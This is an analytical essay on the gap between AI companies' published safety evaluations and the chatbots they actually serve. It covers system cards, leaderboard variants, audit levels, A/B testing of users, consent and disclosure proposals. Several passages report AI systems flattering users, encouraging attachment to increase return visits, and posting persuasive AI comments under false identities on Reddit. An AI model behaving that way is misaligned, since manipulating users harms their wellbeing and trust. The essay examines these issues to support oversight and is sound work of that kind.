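Most of the companies publish safety results, but almost none specify exactly what the results apply to. Meta had the lowest total score but met four of these seven criteria, as many as OpenAI.

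OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 contains detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers choose a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI did not state in the card which snapshot it tested. A customer could guess from the date but has no public way to confirm the guess.

Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard. Its recent API model names refer to fixed snapshots, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations were run on the final released snapshot. However, some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

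A customer who takes Anthropic's word for this can match the model's name to its card, but Abraham and Bucknall wanted a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters in use are the ones the company tested. The model name in an API response is only the company's claim. By this standard, any provider of a closed model would probably fail unless it used something like secure hardware to certify what it runs. The zero is good evidence that outsiders have to trust the companies. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, it is not evidence that the companies serve something other than what they tested. The zero for usage policies matters less, since a company can reasonably apply one policy to all its models.

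More precise identification is possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the version's contents that changes if the contents change. Testers can record the code and request the same version later, although they still have to trust Replicate to run it.

Independent testing could partly make up for missing documentation, but Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine companies restrict it in their terms of service. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. The other five forbid customers from using the service to develop competing products, a rule that a company could try to apply to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence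 that academic testers face the same risk.

### Four premises behind a safety claim

The claim that a chatbot is safe because its model did well in tests depends on four premises:

1. A particular checkpoint, meaning a saved state of the model's weights, did well in the tests.
2. The company serves that checkpoint in a configuration that behaves as it did in the tests.
3. Nothing that the company has changed since then makes a material difference.
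4. All of this also holds for every arm of every experiment on users.

If a reader thinks each of the four premises is 90% likely to be true, and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. If any premise is false, the chatbot may still be safe, but the test results no longer show that it is.

Test results can also be hard to interpret. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask companies to state the exact model version, the active safeguards and the number of runs. Companies also choose which settings to report. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it noted that the model's scores were "the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The maximum is a cautious measure of how dangerous a model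 could be, but it can overstate how well the model will work for an ordinary customer. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI did not always properly explain in the system card how it had run the evaluations.

Published results can also be wrong at first. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluations. OpenAI deserves credit for including the log, since without it a reader could not tell why two copies of the card differ.

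A company may test one checkpoint and release another. *Scope of testing*, a copy of part of OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model, lists results from both a "near-final" checkpoint and the version released on December 5. According to *Scope of testing*, OpenAI kept training the model between the two so that it would follow instructions and formats better, and judged that its earlier tests of serious risks still applied. OpenAI may well have been right, but readers have only its judgment to rely on.

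Anthropic now states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 adds that outside evaluators test "different iterations of the model", for example with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. An outside test cited in the card may therefore not describe the released model. A single card can also cover products that a company has not tested equally. *GPT-5.5 system card*, an unsigned summary of OpenAI's document, says that OpenAI tested the more powerful Pro setting separately only "in certain cases", where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

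A test of the right checkpoint can still misdescribe the product if the rest of the system differs. OpenAI ran Astra's main tests of harmful requests without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, to check that the model's own behavior was acceptable. This makes the tests stricter, but they do not measure ChatGPT. The prompts were also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

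Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much a model's configuration can affect test results. The two products have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Anthropic chose which product to test based on the subject. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8 because its safeguards passed flagged requests to that model, so its scores partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

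Anthropic also found that the new model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely corrected this by changing the system prompt of its chat app, and planned to work on the problem in later training. Developers who use the API without that prompt do not get the correction. For the app's users, the correction depends on a prompt that Anthropic can edit at any time without changing the model's weights, and could vary between users in an A/B test.

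The same model can behave differently when another company hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and that OpenAI's own API does not have this filter.

Later changes can make even an accurate card out of date. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that the scores for earlier models "may reflect later versions of those models" and can differ from the scores published at launch. Two cards can therefore give different but correct scores for the same model name. Anyone who combines figures from several cards to compare models may mistake an update to an old model, or a change in the test, for an improvement in a new one.

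Anthropic had to revise the Fable 5 card two days after the release, when the company made the model's hidden limits visible. Change logs are often less informative. Eight of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's review keep a change log, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behavior of existing models, and two point out which changes affect safety.

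The premise about experiments has the least public support. Anthropic's standard statement covers final model snapshots, so by itself it gives no assurance about candidate models that users try before release or about new system prompts. Meta did give such an assurance for its AI characters, but only in a research paper long after the tests. Abraham and Bucknall's 29 questions do not cover experiments or routing.

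When a small share of users have an untested variant, a system card can still be a good guide to a common behavior, such as excessive caution, but leave a lot of uncertainty about a rare and dangerous one. Suppose 99% of users have the variant in the system card, which misbehaves on 0.2% of prompts, and the company has published nothing about what the other 1% have. The rate over all users could be anywhere from 0.198%, if the other variants never misbehave, to 1.198%, if they always do. The upper limit, though extreme, is about six times the published rate. If the published rate were 30%, the same calculation would give a range of 29.7% to 30.7%.

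### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Leaderboards raise a similar question about performance claims. On Chatbot Arena, each model's score is based on users' votes. In 2025, Llama 4's score came from real votes, but for a different version from the one Meta released to the public.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how often companies test variants on the site before release. It combined several sources covering two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in one month before the release of Llama 4. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of all the variants they entered, or guarantee that a listed model was the same as the one in the company's public API.

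Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the votes are honest. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of six points. On average, the highest score will be about two standard errors, or 12 points, above the true value. A model that was really 12 points better than another would win about 51.7% of comparisons between them, so an error of this size mainly affects the ranking of models that are already close.

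Arena, the company that operates the site, disputed much of the study. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger companies entered more because they developed more. It calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would raise the winner's score by about 11 points, and that this advantage would shrink toward zero as new votes came in. It said the study's much larger figure, more than 100 points, came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily.

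Arena also argued that helping a company find its best model is good. That is fair if the variants really differ and the company releases the winner, because the higher score then reflects a better product. New votes on the winning entry correct for luck, but they don't help when a company enters one model and releases another, as happened with Llama 4.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model less often than others. By Arena's count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues disclosed their interest and explained that Cohere had entered private variants to measure the effect of doing so.

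*The Leaderboard Illusion* warned that companies could train on the prompts and votes they received from Arena. In the paper's experiment, raising the share of such data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show an equal gain on the leaderboard itself. The experiment does show that training on this kind of data can improve a model's performance on similar questions.

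Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and allow each company perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena adopted neither idea in the plans it announced in its 2025 reply. It planned to state that companies may test several variants and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would also label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, although its expected advantage from luck would be about three quarters of the advantage from testing 27. Readers also could not learn from the label whether the entry and the released model were the same.

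McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies might select among variants in safety tests too. Reporting the highest score for a dangerous capability across many checkpoints is cautious, but reporting the lowest rate of harmful answers across them would make the released model look safer than it is.

### What auditors would need to see

An outside evaluator with privileged access could settle some of these questions, but companies sometimes change the model during the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including updates that invalidate earlier results and unannounced switches to compressed or weaker models when a service is overloaded. Evaluators often cannot tell when this has happened. They rarely get more than a few weeks for a test, so starting again may be impossible.

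These observations come largely from the experience of the paper's 48 authors, many of whom work for organizations that evaluate AI models. They are well placed to know, but they also have an interest in more auditing. They do not report how often such changes occur or which companies make them. Anthropic has denied that it lowers quality because of demand.

Brundage and colleagues warn about two problems directly relevant to experiments on users. The first, portfolio blindness, occurs when an auditor examines a company's best-known model and misses a riskier variant elsewhere. The second, configuration drift, occurs when the company changes the system around an unchanged model. Their examples include a looser filter and new routing rules "for a subset of users", as in some A/B tests.

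They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors can see and how far they rely on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | How auditors link the tested system to the deployed one | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mostly by relying on the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | By comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models | $1 million or more |
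| 3, high | Several years | By continuously monitoring models, releases and computing use | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | By using secure hardware and logs that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year |

Most evaluators have only been able to send prompts and read answers. For the second level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see part of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of release decisions. They also want auditors to be able to remove the safeguards and interview staff. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It calls the third very difficult with current methods, and the fourth infeasible.

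Comparing signatures at the second level would catch a company that submitted one model for audit and served another to everyone. It could still miss a small experiment, because the auditor has to sample the deployed model from some set of accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors who assess controls across a whole platform should not get special treatment, since they would then no longer see what users see. If the company exempts the auditors' accounts from experiments, their results will apply only to the default variant. To cover the other variants, auditors would need the list of live experiments, the configuration of each arm and the share of users in it, all of which the company already has.

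An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the model version, safety settings and deployment route on which each conclusion depends, and want the conclusion to lapse or lose status when one of these changes materially. They suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, major releases as they happen, and settings and API behavior continuously and automatically.

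### The case against a report for every change

Companies have practical reasons not to publish a full safety report each time they change something. OpenAI, for example, set out to remove about 140 feature flags from Codex. Even if each flag had only a one-page report, most of the pages would describe changes that no reader would care about, and the important ones would be easy to miss.

Companies also check changes internally, with more computing power and better access than any outsider has. OpenAI states that it keeps monitoring the categories in its safety tests after launch and adjusts its safeguards as needed. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, since a precise description of a filter could help people get around it. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They want a balance between having outsiders review every change and having too few checks,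 and they would let companies publish shortened reports if an auditor had seen the full version.

Changes that look minor but still matter, such as the limit on the length of Claude Code's replies, weaken this case. Checking small changes one at a time can also miss the harm they do in combination, as in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Companies can disclose changes without writing a full report. Two of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's review already publish change logs that software can read, so a researcher can automatically pick out the entries for one model and one week from a list too long to read.

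## Consent to experiments on chatbot users

Chatbot companies do not usually ask users to agree to an A/B test. A university researcher running the same test would normally need approval from an ethics committee and often the users' informed consent, meaning that users agree after learning the study's purpose, procedure and risks. These requirements depend more on who runs and funds a test than on how much harm it could do.

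### What the rules require

The main US rules are in the Common Rule, a regulation that covers research on people carried out or funded by about 20 federal departments and agencies. Many universities also follow it for their other research. The rule defines research as systematic study meant to produce generally applicable knowledge. If OpenAI tests two system prompts at its own expense, no federal money is involved, and the company can argue that the test isn't research because it is only meant to improve a product. Maryland applies the Common Rule to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it, but a product test may still not count as research.

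Even under the Common Rule, researchers do not always need consent. An institutional review board (the US term for an ethics committee) can waive it if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform people afterward. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, by Vogt, Heck and colleagues, reports that boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials that would become impracticable or uninformative if researchers had to ask for it. A university might get permission to test two system prompts without asking users for consent. If a company runs the same test, the main difference is that no independent body decides whether the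 risk is minimal.

Companies mention testing only in general terms in the documents users accept. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic listed research and improving their services among their reasons for using people's data. Google listed improving its services and developing new ones, and said in its terms of service that it sometimes adds or removes features. None of the three asked users to agree to a particular experiment.

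Chatbot privacy settings mostly control whether the company may train models on a person's conversations, so someone who opts out of training can still be in an A/B test. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) found that at least two providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down click silently override the training opt-out for the whole conversation. Companies also use these clicks to compare the arms of experiments.

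European data protection law may add requirements. An A/B test normally involves personal data, because the company records which version each account gets and what the person does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for this, but that basis doesn't have to be consent. A company can rely on its legitimate interests if the users' interests do not outweigh them, and users then have a right to object. The company must also tell people why it uses their data. Using health information usually requires explicit consent or a specific exception, so a test of how a chatbot responds to distress is harder to justify than a test of a menu. But the GDPR mainly regulates what a company does with data, so it does not directly settle whether the company may give some people a more flattering chatbot.

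### Three experiments that drew objections

The best-known dispute over consent to an online experiment concerns Facebook's study of emotional contagion, the spread of feelings from one person to another. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, researchers randomly assigned about 700,000 users to one week of news feeds with slightly more positive language, slightly more negative language, or no change. Facebook hid some emotional posts to do this in January 2012, and published the results with academic co-authors in 2014. When it hid positive posts, users wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

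The paper cited users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University's review board had decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment itself for internal purposes. The journal later published a statement of concern about the lack of consent, but noted that the Common Rule did not bind a private company.

The average effect was tiny, but it could have been the same if one user in a hundred had reacted strongly and the others not at all. A later experiment varied how many close and distant contacts LinkedIn suggested to its users. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* that this could have affected people's job prospects in ways that nobody will ever fully know.

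The first widely discussed case to involve a large language model arose in January 2023 at Koko, a nonprofit whose users give one another emotional support. Its co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that Koko had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to help about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies to people seeking support, and volunteers could send the drafts as written or edit them first. According to Morris, people rated these messages higher than those that volunteers wrote alone, and response times fell by half. But Koko withdrew the feature because, he wrote, simulated empathy felt empty once people learned that a machine had helped.

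Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that the feature was optional and that everyone knew about it during the few days it was available. Whether users consented depends largely on these claims, but the main evidence for them, as for the ratings, is Morris's own account.

The third case was an academic study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025), the researchers read the comments before posting them. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments, which earned 137 "deltas" (marks that users award when a comment changes their view), or about one for every 13 comments.

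Some of the accounts had invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. eWEEK's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers later told the moderators about the study and apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but maintained that "it was crucial to conduct a study of this kind".

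*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher. Its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

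*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, summarizes the forum's objections. Members had not consented, the accounts used false identities, and the researchers tailored arguments to individuals without permission. It also argues that such a study can harm a whole community, which relies on its members being who they claim to be, and individual consent forms do not address that harm.

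People who use ChatGPT or Claude know that they are talking to a machine, so an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot is less deceptive than the Zurich study. It is more like Facebook's experiment, in which people knew that software arranged their news feeds but did not know that it was arranging theirs differently that week.

### Do people object to being tested?

Public anger is a poor measure of what most people think, because those who don't mind an experiment rarely write about it. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) therefore measured attitudes directly, in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, some read about a plan to put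 up posters, and others read about a plan to assign patients at random to one method or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge scored 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

Six of seven further scenarios, on subjects such as genetic testing and retirement plans, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In the four studies where the researchers classified participants' comments, 18% of people who rated an experiment complained that nobody had asked or informed those affected. Fewer than 1% of people who rated a policy applied to everyone made this complaint, although the policy descriptions didn't mention asking anyone either. Healthcare workers responded much like the general public.

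Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) objected in *Experimentation Aversion* that this result could arise even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose one dessert contains dairy, which 30% of people cannot eat, and another contains peanuts, which a different 30% cannot eat. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that assigns people to one or the other is unacceptable to 60%. In the seven further scenarios, the experiment scored 3.48 on average, and each person's less acceptable policy scored an estimated 3.44.

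The original figures fit this explanation well. In the retirement scenario, 19.4% of participants objected to each policy and 36.8% objected to the experiment, slightly less than the 38.8% obtained by adding the objections to the two policies. Participants still showed an aversion to the experiment in the hospital scenario and in another about blood pressure drugs, but Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to details of the stories. For instance, participants learned only in the experiment version that the hospital director knew of two useful reminders and was withholding one from each patient.

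A stronger test is to ask the same person about both policies and the experiment. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) did this with 1,955 people. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example cannot explain. But 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options.

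In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023), Mažar and two colleagues from Aarhus University changed the original wording, added other Western countries and offered more ways to respond. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they found a general aversion in only one of seven studies, which was an exact repetition of the original. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023), Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied that the team had changed many things at once, so nobody could tell which change had removed the effect. They added that some of the team's own measures still showed it.

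Between August 2020 and February 2021, Vogt and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public about medical trials. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. Together, these studies are good evidence that a substantial minority can dislike an experiment even when they would accept either option, but the size of that minority depends heavily on the subject and wording.

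Consent may not satisfy all of these people. Vogt and colleagues mention separate work in which many people still objected when the description said that participants would give consent. Straub and colleagues, however, asked 499 US social media users what affected their concern about academic experiments on such sites, and whether participants knew about the study ranked first of nine factors. 38.3% of respondents called it extremely important, compared with 21.2% for the kind of data collected and 11.2% for the length of data collection. Respondents generally found four real experiments somewhat acceptable.

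*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for data sharing. In its survey, 300 US ChatGPT users each judged 30 short descriptions of someone receiving their conversations. Asking for consent, making the conversations anonymous and removing personal details made the sharing more acceptable. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. A good purpose may therefore not make users more willing to accept an experiment, although these users were judging data sharing and not a change in how the chatbot behaves.

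All the evidence on experiment aversion comes from studies in which people read short descriptions of both options. In a hidden test of a chatbot, users cannot see the options and may find one of them unacceptable. People who object to an overly flattering model would have good reason to object to a test of it, whatever they think of experiments in general.

### The case for testing without asking

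Meyer and colleagues argue that experiments shouldn't be treated as uniquely suspect, because a company that changes its product for everyone without testing the change is also experimenting on its users, but without controls and without learning much. The education company Pearson drew criticism for showing encouraging messages in its software to some students and not others. The students who saw no messages tried more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have given the messages to every student and never discovered this difference. In the slides for a 2019 talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer went further and argued that organizations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

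This is a strong argument for testing a change that a company would otherwise release to everyone, but a weaker one when the company would never have released the variant. Chai Research delayed its chatbot's replies to measure how much sooner people left, and it would hardly have released that delay to all its users as an improvement. Because A/B tests are easy to run, a company may also try ten ideas on users in order to keep one. Users assigned to the other nine then receive variants that would not have existed without the tests.

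Small trials also limit harm, which is probably the best argument for them. Suppose a change to a chatbot with 900 million users causes one additional case of serious harm a month for every 100,000 people who receive it. A general release would cause 9,000 cases a month, while a test on one percent of users would cause 90.

But the test prevents the other cases only if the company detects the harm. If such cases also occur at a rate of one in 100,000 without the change, the company would expect 180 in the test arm and 90 in a control arm of the same size, a difference that chance would almost never produce. With 90,000 people in each arm, it would expect about two cases in the test arm and one in the control arm, too few to conclude anything. A smaller trial puts fewer people at risk but is less likely to reveal a rare harm. Even a large trial will miss the harm if the company records only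 ratings and return visits, as OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update showed.

The last argument is that asking people for consent distorts the result. Suppose 1% of users rely on a chatbot for emotional support, and 5% of them agree to take part in a test, compared with 20% of other users. These emotional-support users would make up about 0.25% of the participants, a quarter of their true share. The company would learn least about them, even though they have the most at stake. Random assignment among volunteers would still give a fair comparison, but only for the kind of people who volunteer. A detailed explanation could also change how people behave, since users who know that a test concerns flattery will look out for it.

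### Why chatbots may need stricter rules

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the risk of an A/B test as usually minimal when the test compares the wording or format of a message. The review recommends more care with sensitive topics and with anything that people might consider manipulative. A change to a chatbot's personality can raise both concerns. It affects every subject that people bring up, many of them serious. Of the ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' survey, 47.0% had discussed health, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal questions. A company that tests a more agreeable system prompt cannot know in advance which users will ask the new variant for advice on such subjects, for example whether to stop taking a medicine.

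Serious effects may also be limited to a few people. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emotionally expressive conversations made up a large part of use for only a small group. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* notes that this makes the effects hard to study, because they may disappear in averages across the platform. An experiment can therefore pose minimal risk to a typical user but more than minimal risk to someone in that group. A review board would have to consider both risks, but a company that sees only the average difference between two arms on a dashboard has little reason to do so.

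People also rely on a chatbot to behave as it did yesterday. A programmer who has planned a week's work around Claude Code can lose time if an experiment shortens the tool's plans, as happened to some customers in March 2026. Someone who confides in a chatbot may take a sudden change of tone personally. An ordinary update can cause the same problems, but if it is announced, users can read about it and adjust. In a hidden test, they may blame their own instructions or waste hours looking for a fault.

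Accepting the terms of use is weak evidence that a user agreed to a particular risk. To give informed consent, a person must be able to learn what will happen and refuse without penalty. Terms that mention only research and improvement do not describe a test that the company may design a year later, and users can refuse only by giving up the product. Straub and colleagues treat the idea that users consent to an experiment by accepting a platform's terms as an example of poor ethical reasoning. General terms can still warn people that a product will change, and they may provide a legal basis for some uses of data.

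### Selecting for users who return

The AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka has raised a different objection, about the combined effect of many tests. Companies frequently change their chatbots' training, system prompts and features. If they keep only the changes that improve figures such as return visits, the tests work as a slow form of training, whatever the engineers intended. A chatbot can bring people back by being more useful, but also by agreeing with them, ending each answer with another question, hiding its uncertainty or encouraging emotional attachment. These other methods are often easier than making the chatbot more useful, so some of the changes companies keep will bring users back without helping them.

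An invented example shows how this could add up. Suppose each proposed change makes a chatbot more or less flattering at random, and the correlation between its effect on flattery and its effect on return visits is only 0.3. If the company keeps only the changes that increase return visits, and both effects follow a bell curve, the average change it keeps will increase flattery by

0.3 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.24

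standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the size of a typical change. After 20 such changes, the total increase would average about 4.8 typical changes, and the chance that the chatbot had become more flattering overall would be about 86%. If the company had chosen changes without regard to return visits, it would be 50%. Nobody would have had to propose a change in order to make the chatbot flatter people.

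Paleka acknowledged that the pressure from such tests is weak, because each decision to keep or reject a change provides at most one bit of information. In late 2025, Paleka did not think A/B tests had yet played a major part in shaping chatbots' behavior, but expected them to matter more as companies competed over personalization. As a remedy, Paleka proposed evaluations that measure whether a model tries to keep users by means other than helping them.

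The known experiments partly support this concern. Variants that brought people back won live tests at OpenAI and Chai Research, and OpenAI's winner turned out to be too flattering. But live tests can also work against flattery. In Meta's tests, users liked one version less even though it had scored highly on the company's own reward model. The danger depends on what a company measures and whether it checks each winner for side effects.

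Consent would not remove this danger. If volunteers also return more often to a flattering chatbot, a test on volunteers will select the same variant. But Paleka's argument weakens one justification for testing without consent, that the test is for users' benefit, because a company that measures only return visits cannot show that it is.

### Ways to ask some users or limit some tests

There are several options between asking everybody about every test and asking nobody. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025), which deals with academic research online, offers a decision tree that begins with whether individual consent is possible. It accepts that researchers may sometimes go ahead without consent when the public interest is at stake. Companies could adopt a similar approach, but a commercial interest in more daily users is a weaker reason to skip consent than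 a public interest.

A company can first try a risky variant on volunteers who opt in and know that they have it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to do this with some models. Volunteers can report problems more usefully because they know what they are testing. They are probably more enthusiastic and technically skilled than other users, so the company may still need a broader test before release, but it can first fix the faults that the volunteers noticed.

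Letting users opt out of experiments through an account setting would preserve most of the sample, since few people change default settings. It would be technically easy because experiment software can already exclude chosen accounts. Researchers who turned the setting on could also be more confident that several accounts had the same variant, although their results would then describe only the default product. The setting would have to cover changes in the model's behavior as well as visible features, and clicking a feedback button should not override it.

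**Notice and explanation afterward.** If advance details would spoil a test, the company can tell users in general terms that it runs tests, then explain the specific test when it ends. The Common Rule has a similar provision for studies done without consent. Straub and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention such debriefing. For chatbots, a later message giving the dates and nature of the change would help a user understand a strange conversation and could help a researcher explain a result that others failed to reproduce. Explaining a test afterward cannot undo harm from bad advice, so this approach is better suited to low-risk tests.

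A company could send a review board any test that changes how a chatbot responds to distress, health questions or expressions of affection, and let tests of buttons and menus go ahead without review. No board could examine every experiment. Spotify, for example, runs more than 10,000 a year, or about 40 every working day. If only 2% of those raised serious questions, a board would have about four a week to consider.

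The board would need the power to stop a test, because the Zurich researchers went ahead without following their committee's advice. It would also need some independence. Facebook set up an internal review process after the contagion study, but employees who judge their own company's experiments may find it hard to reject one that is expected to attract more users. Straub and colleagues warn that ethical review can become form-filling, and that researchers then treat approval as proof that a study is harmless. Approval at the start relies entirely on predictions, but a board that also looked at results during the test could stop it when harm appeared.

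Children cannot give the same consent as adults, and a chatbot's personality may affect them more, so a company could keep known and suspected minors out of tests that change the model's behavior. Age prediction will still wrongly include some teenagers and exclude some adults. If the company tests a variant only on adults and then releases it to everyone, teenagers will receive a change that nobody has tested on people their age. Excluding minors from the test protects them only if the company also keeps the new variant from them until it has other evidence, for example from conversations with simulated teenagers or a small study with parental consent. The same applies to people in distress, whom a company might also want to exclude.

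## What companies could be required to disclose

Most of the information that outside testers lack is already in companies' experiment logs, which record who received which variant and when. A law could require companies to release some of it to users, researchers or auditors. No single measure would be enough, because a tester may need to know about a rare variant that their tests missed, while a customer may need to know whether last year's system card still applies.

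### A code on every reply

The company would show a variant identifier with every response, for example in a menu beside the reply, and include it in any conversation that a user exports or shares. The identifier would mainly help people check reported failures. In the earlier example, where 5% of users had the dangerous variant, a checker who couldn't reproduce a reported failure could see whether the original user had a different variant. The checker would have to try 20 accounts on average to find one with the dangerous variant.

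The code would be easy to produce, since the company already logs each assignment, but harder to design. Twenty simultaneous experiments with two equal arms each would divide ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users among about a million combinations, with only about 860 users in each. With 30 experiments, there would be more combinations than users. A single code for the whole combination would then come close to identifying the person, and two people with the same faulty system prompt would see different codes if they differed in any other experiment. Separate codes for the model, system prompt, settings and tools would show them that they had the same system prompt. Leaving out tests of buttons and menus would make the codes less identifying.

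Two users with identical codes could still get different answers because their chat histories differ. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, recommend that companies offering AI products disclose information about personalization. A simple way would be to mark each reply that drew on memory or earlier chats.

### Frozen copies of the chat product

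Researchers could repeat a study months later if companies offered pinned snapshots of the chat product, preserving the system prompt, settings and tools along with the weights. A company could release a snapshot to researchers with each new default version and keep it available for, say, a year. Readers could also use the snapshots to check old safety claims. The snapshots would not reveal experimental arms unless the company preserved those too.

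The main cost is the hardware needed to keep old models running. Hosting companies already pay this for some models. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API, and kept a Cohere model for about 11 months after Cohere retired it. A frontier model would probably cost more to keep running.

Freezing a product also preserves its faults. A snapshot of ChatGPT from late April 2025 would still flatter people, and an old security filter would remain vulnerable to attacks discovered since. A company could restrict the snapshot to registered researchers and keep updating the filters, but then the snapshot would not be completely fixed. A much cheaper measure would be to publish which dated model the app uses by default, although researchers still wouldn't know the system prompt.

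### A register of experiments

A register would list each experiment's dates, the component changed, the number and type of users affected, the measure of success and the outcome. Auditors could see entries as soon as a test began, and the public could see them later. If the law required publication 90 days after the start, users could have read about Meta's seven-day tests of its AI characters only long after they ended. Researchers would still have learned of the last tests many months before Meta's paper appeared.

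Researchers could use the register to check whether an odd result coincided with an experiment. Someone harmed by a chatbot could look up which variants were in use, but would need the identifier or the company's log to find out which one they had. Recording the measure of success in advance would make it harder for a company to choose a flattering one afterward.

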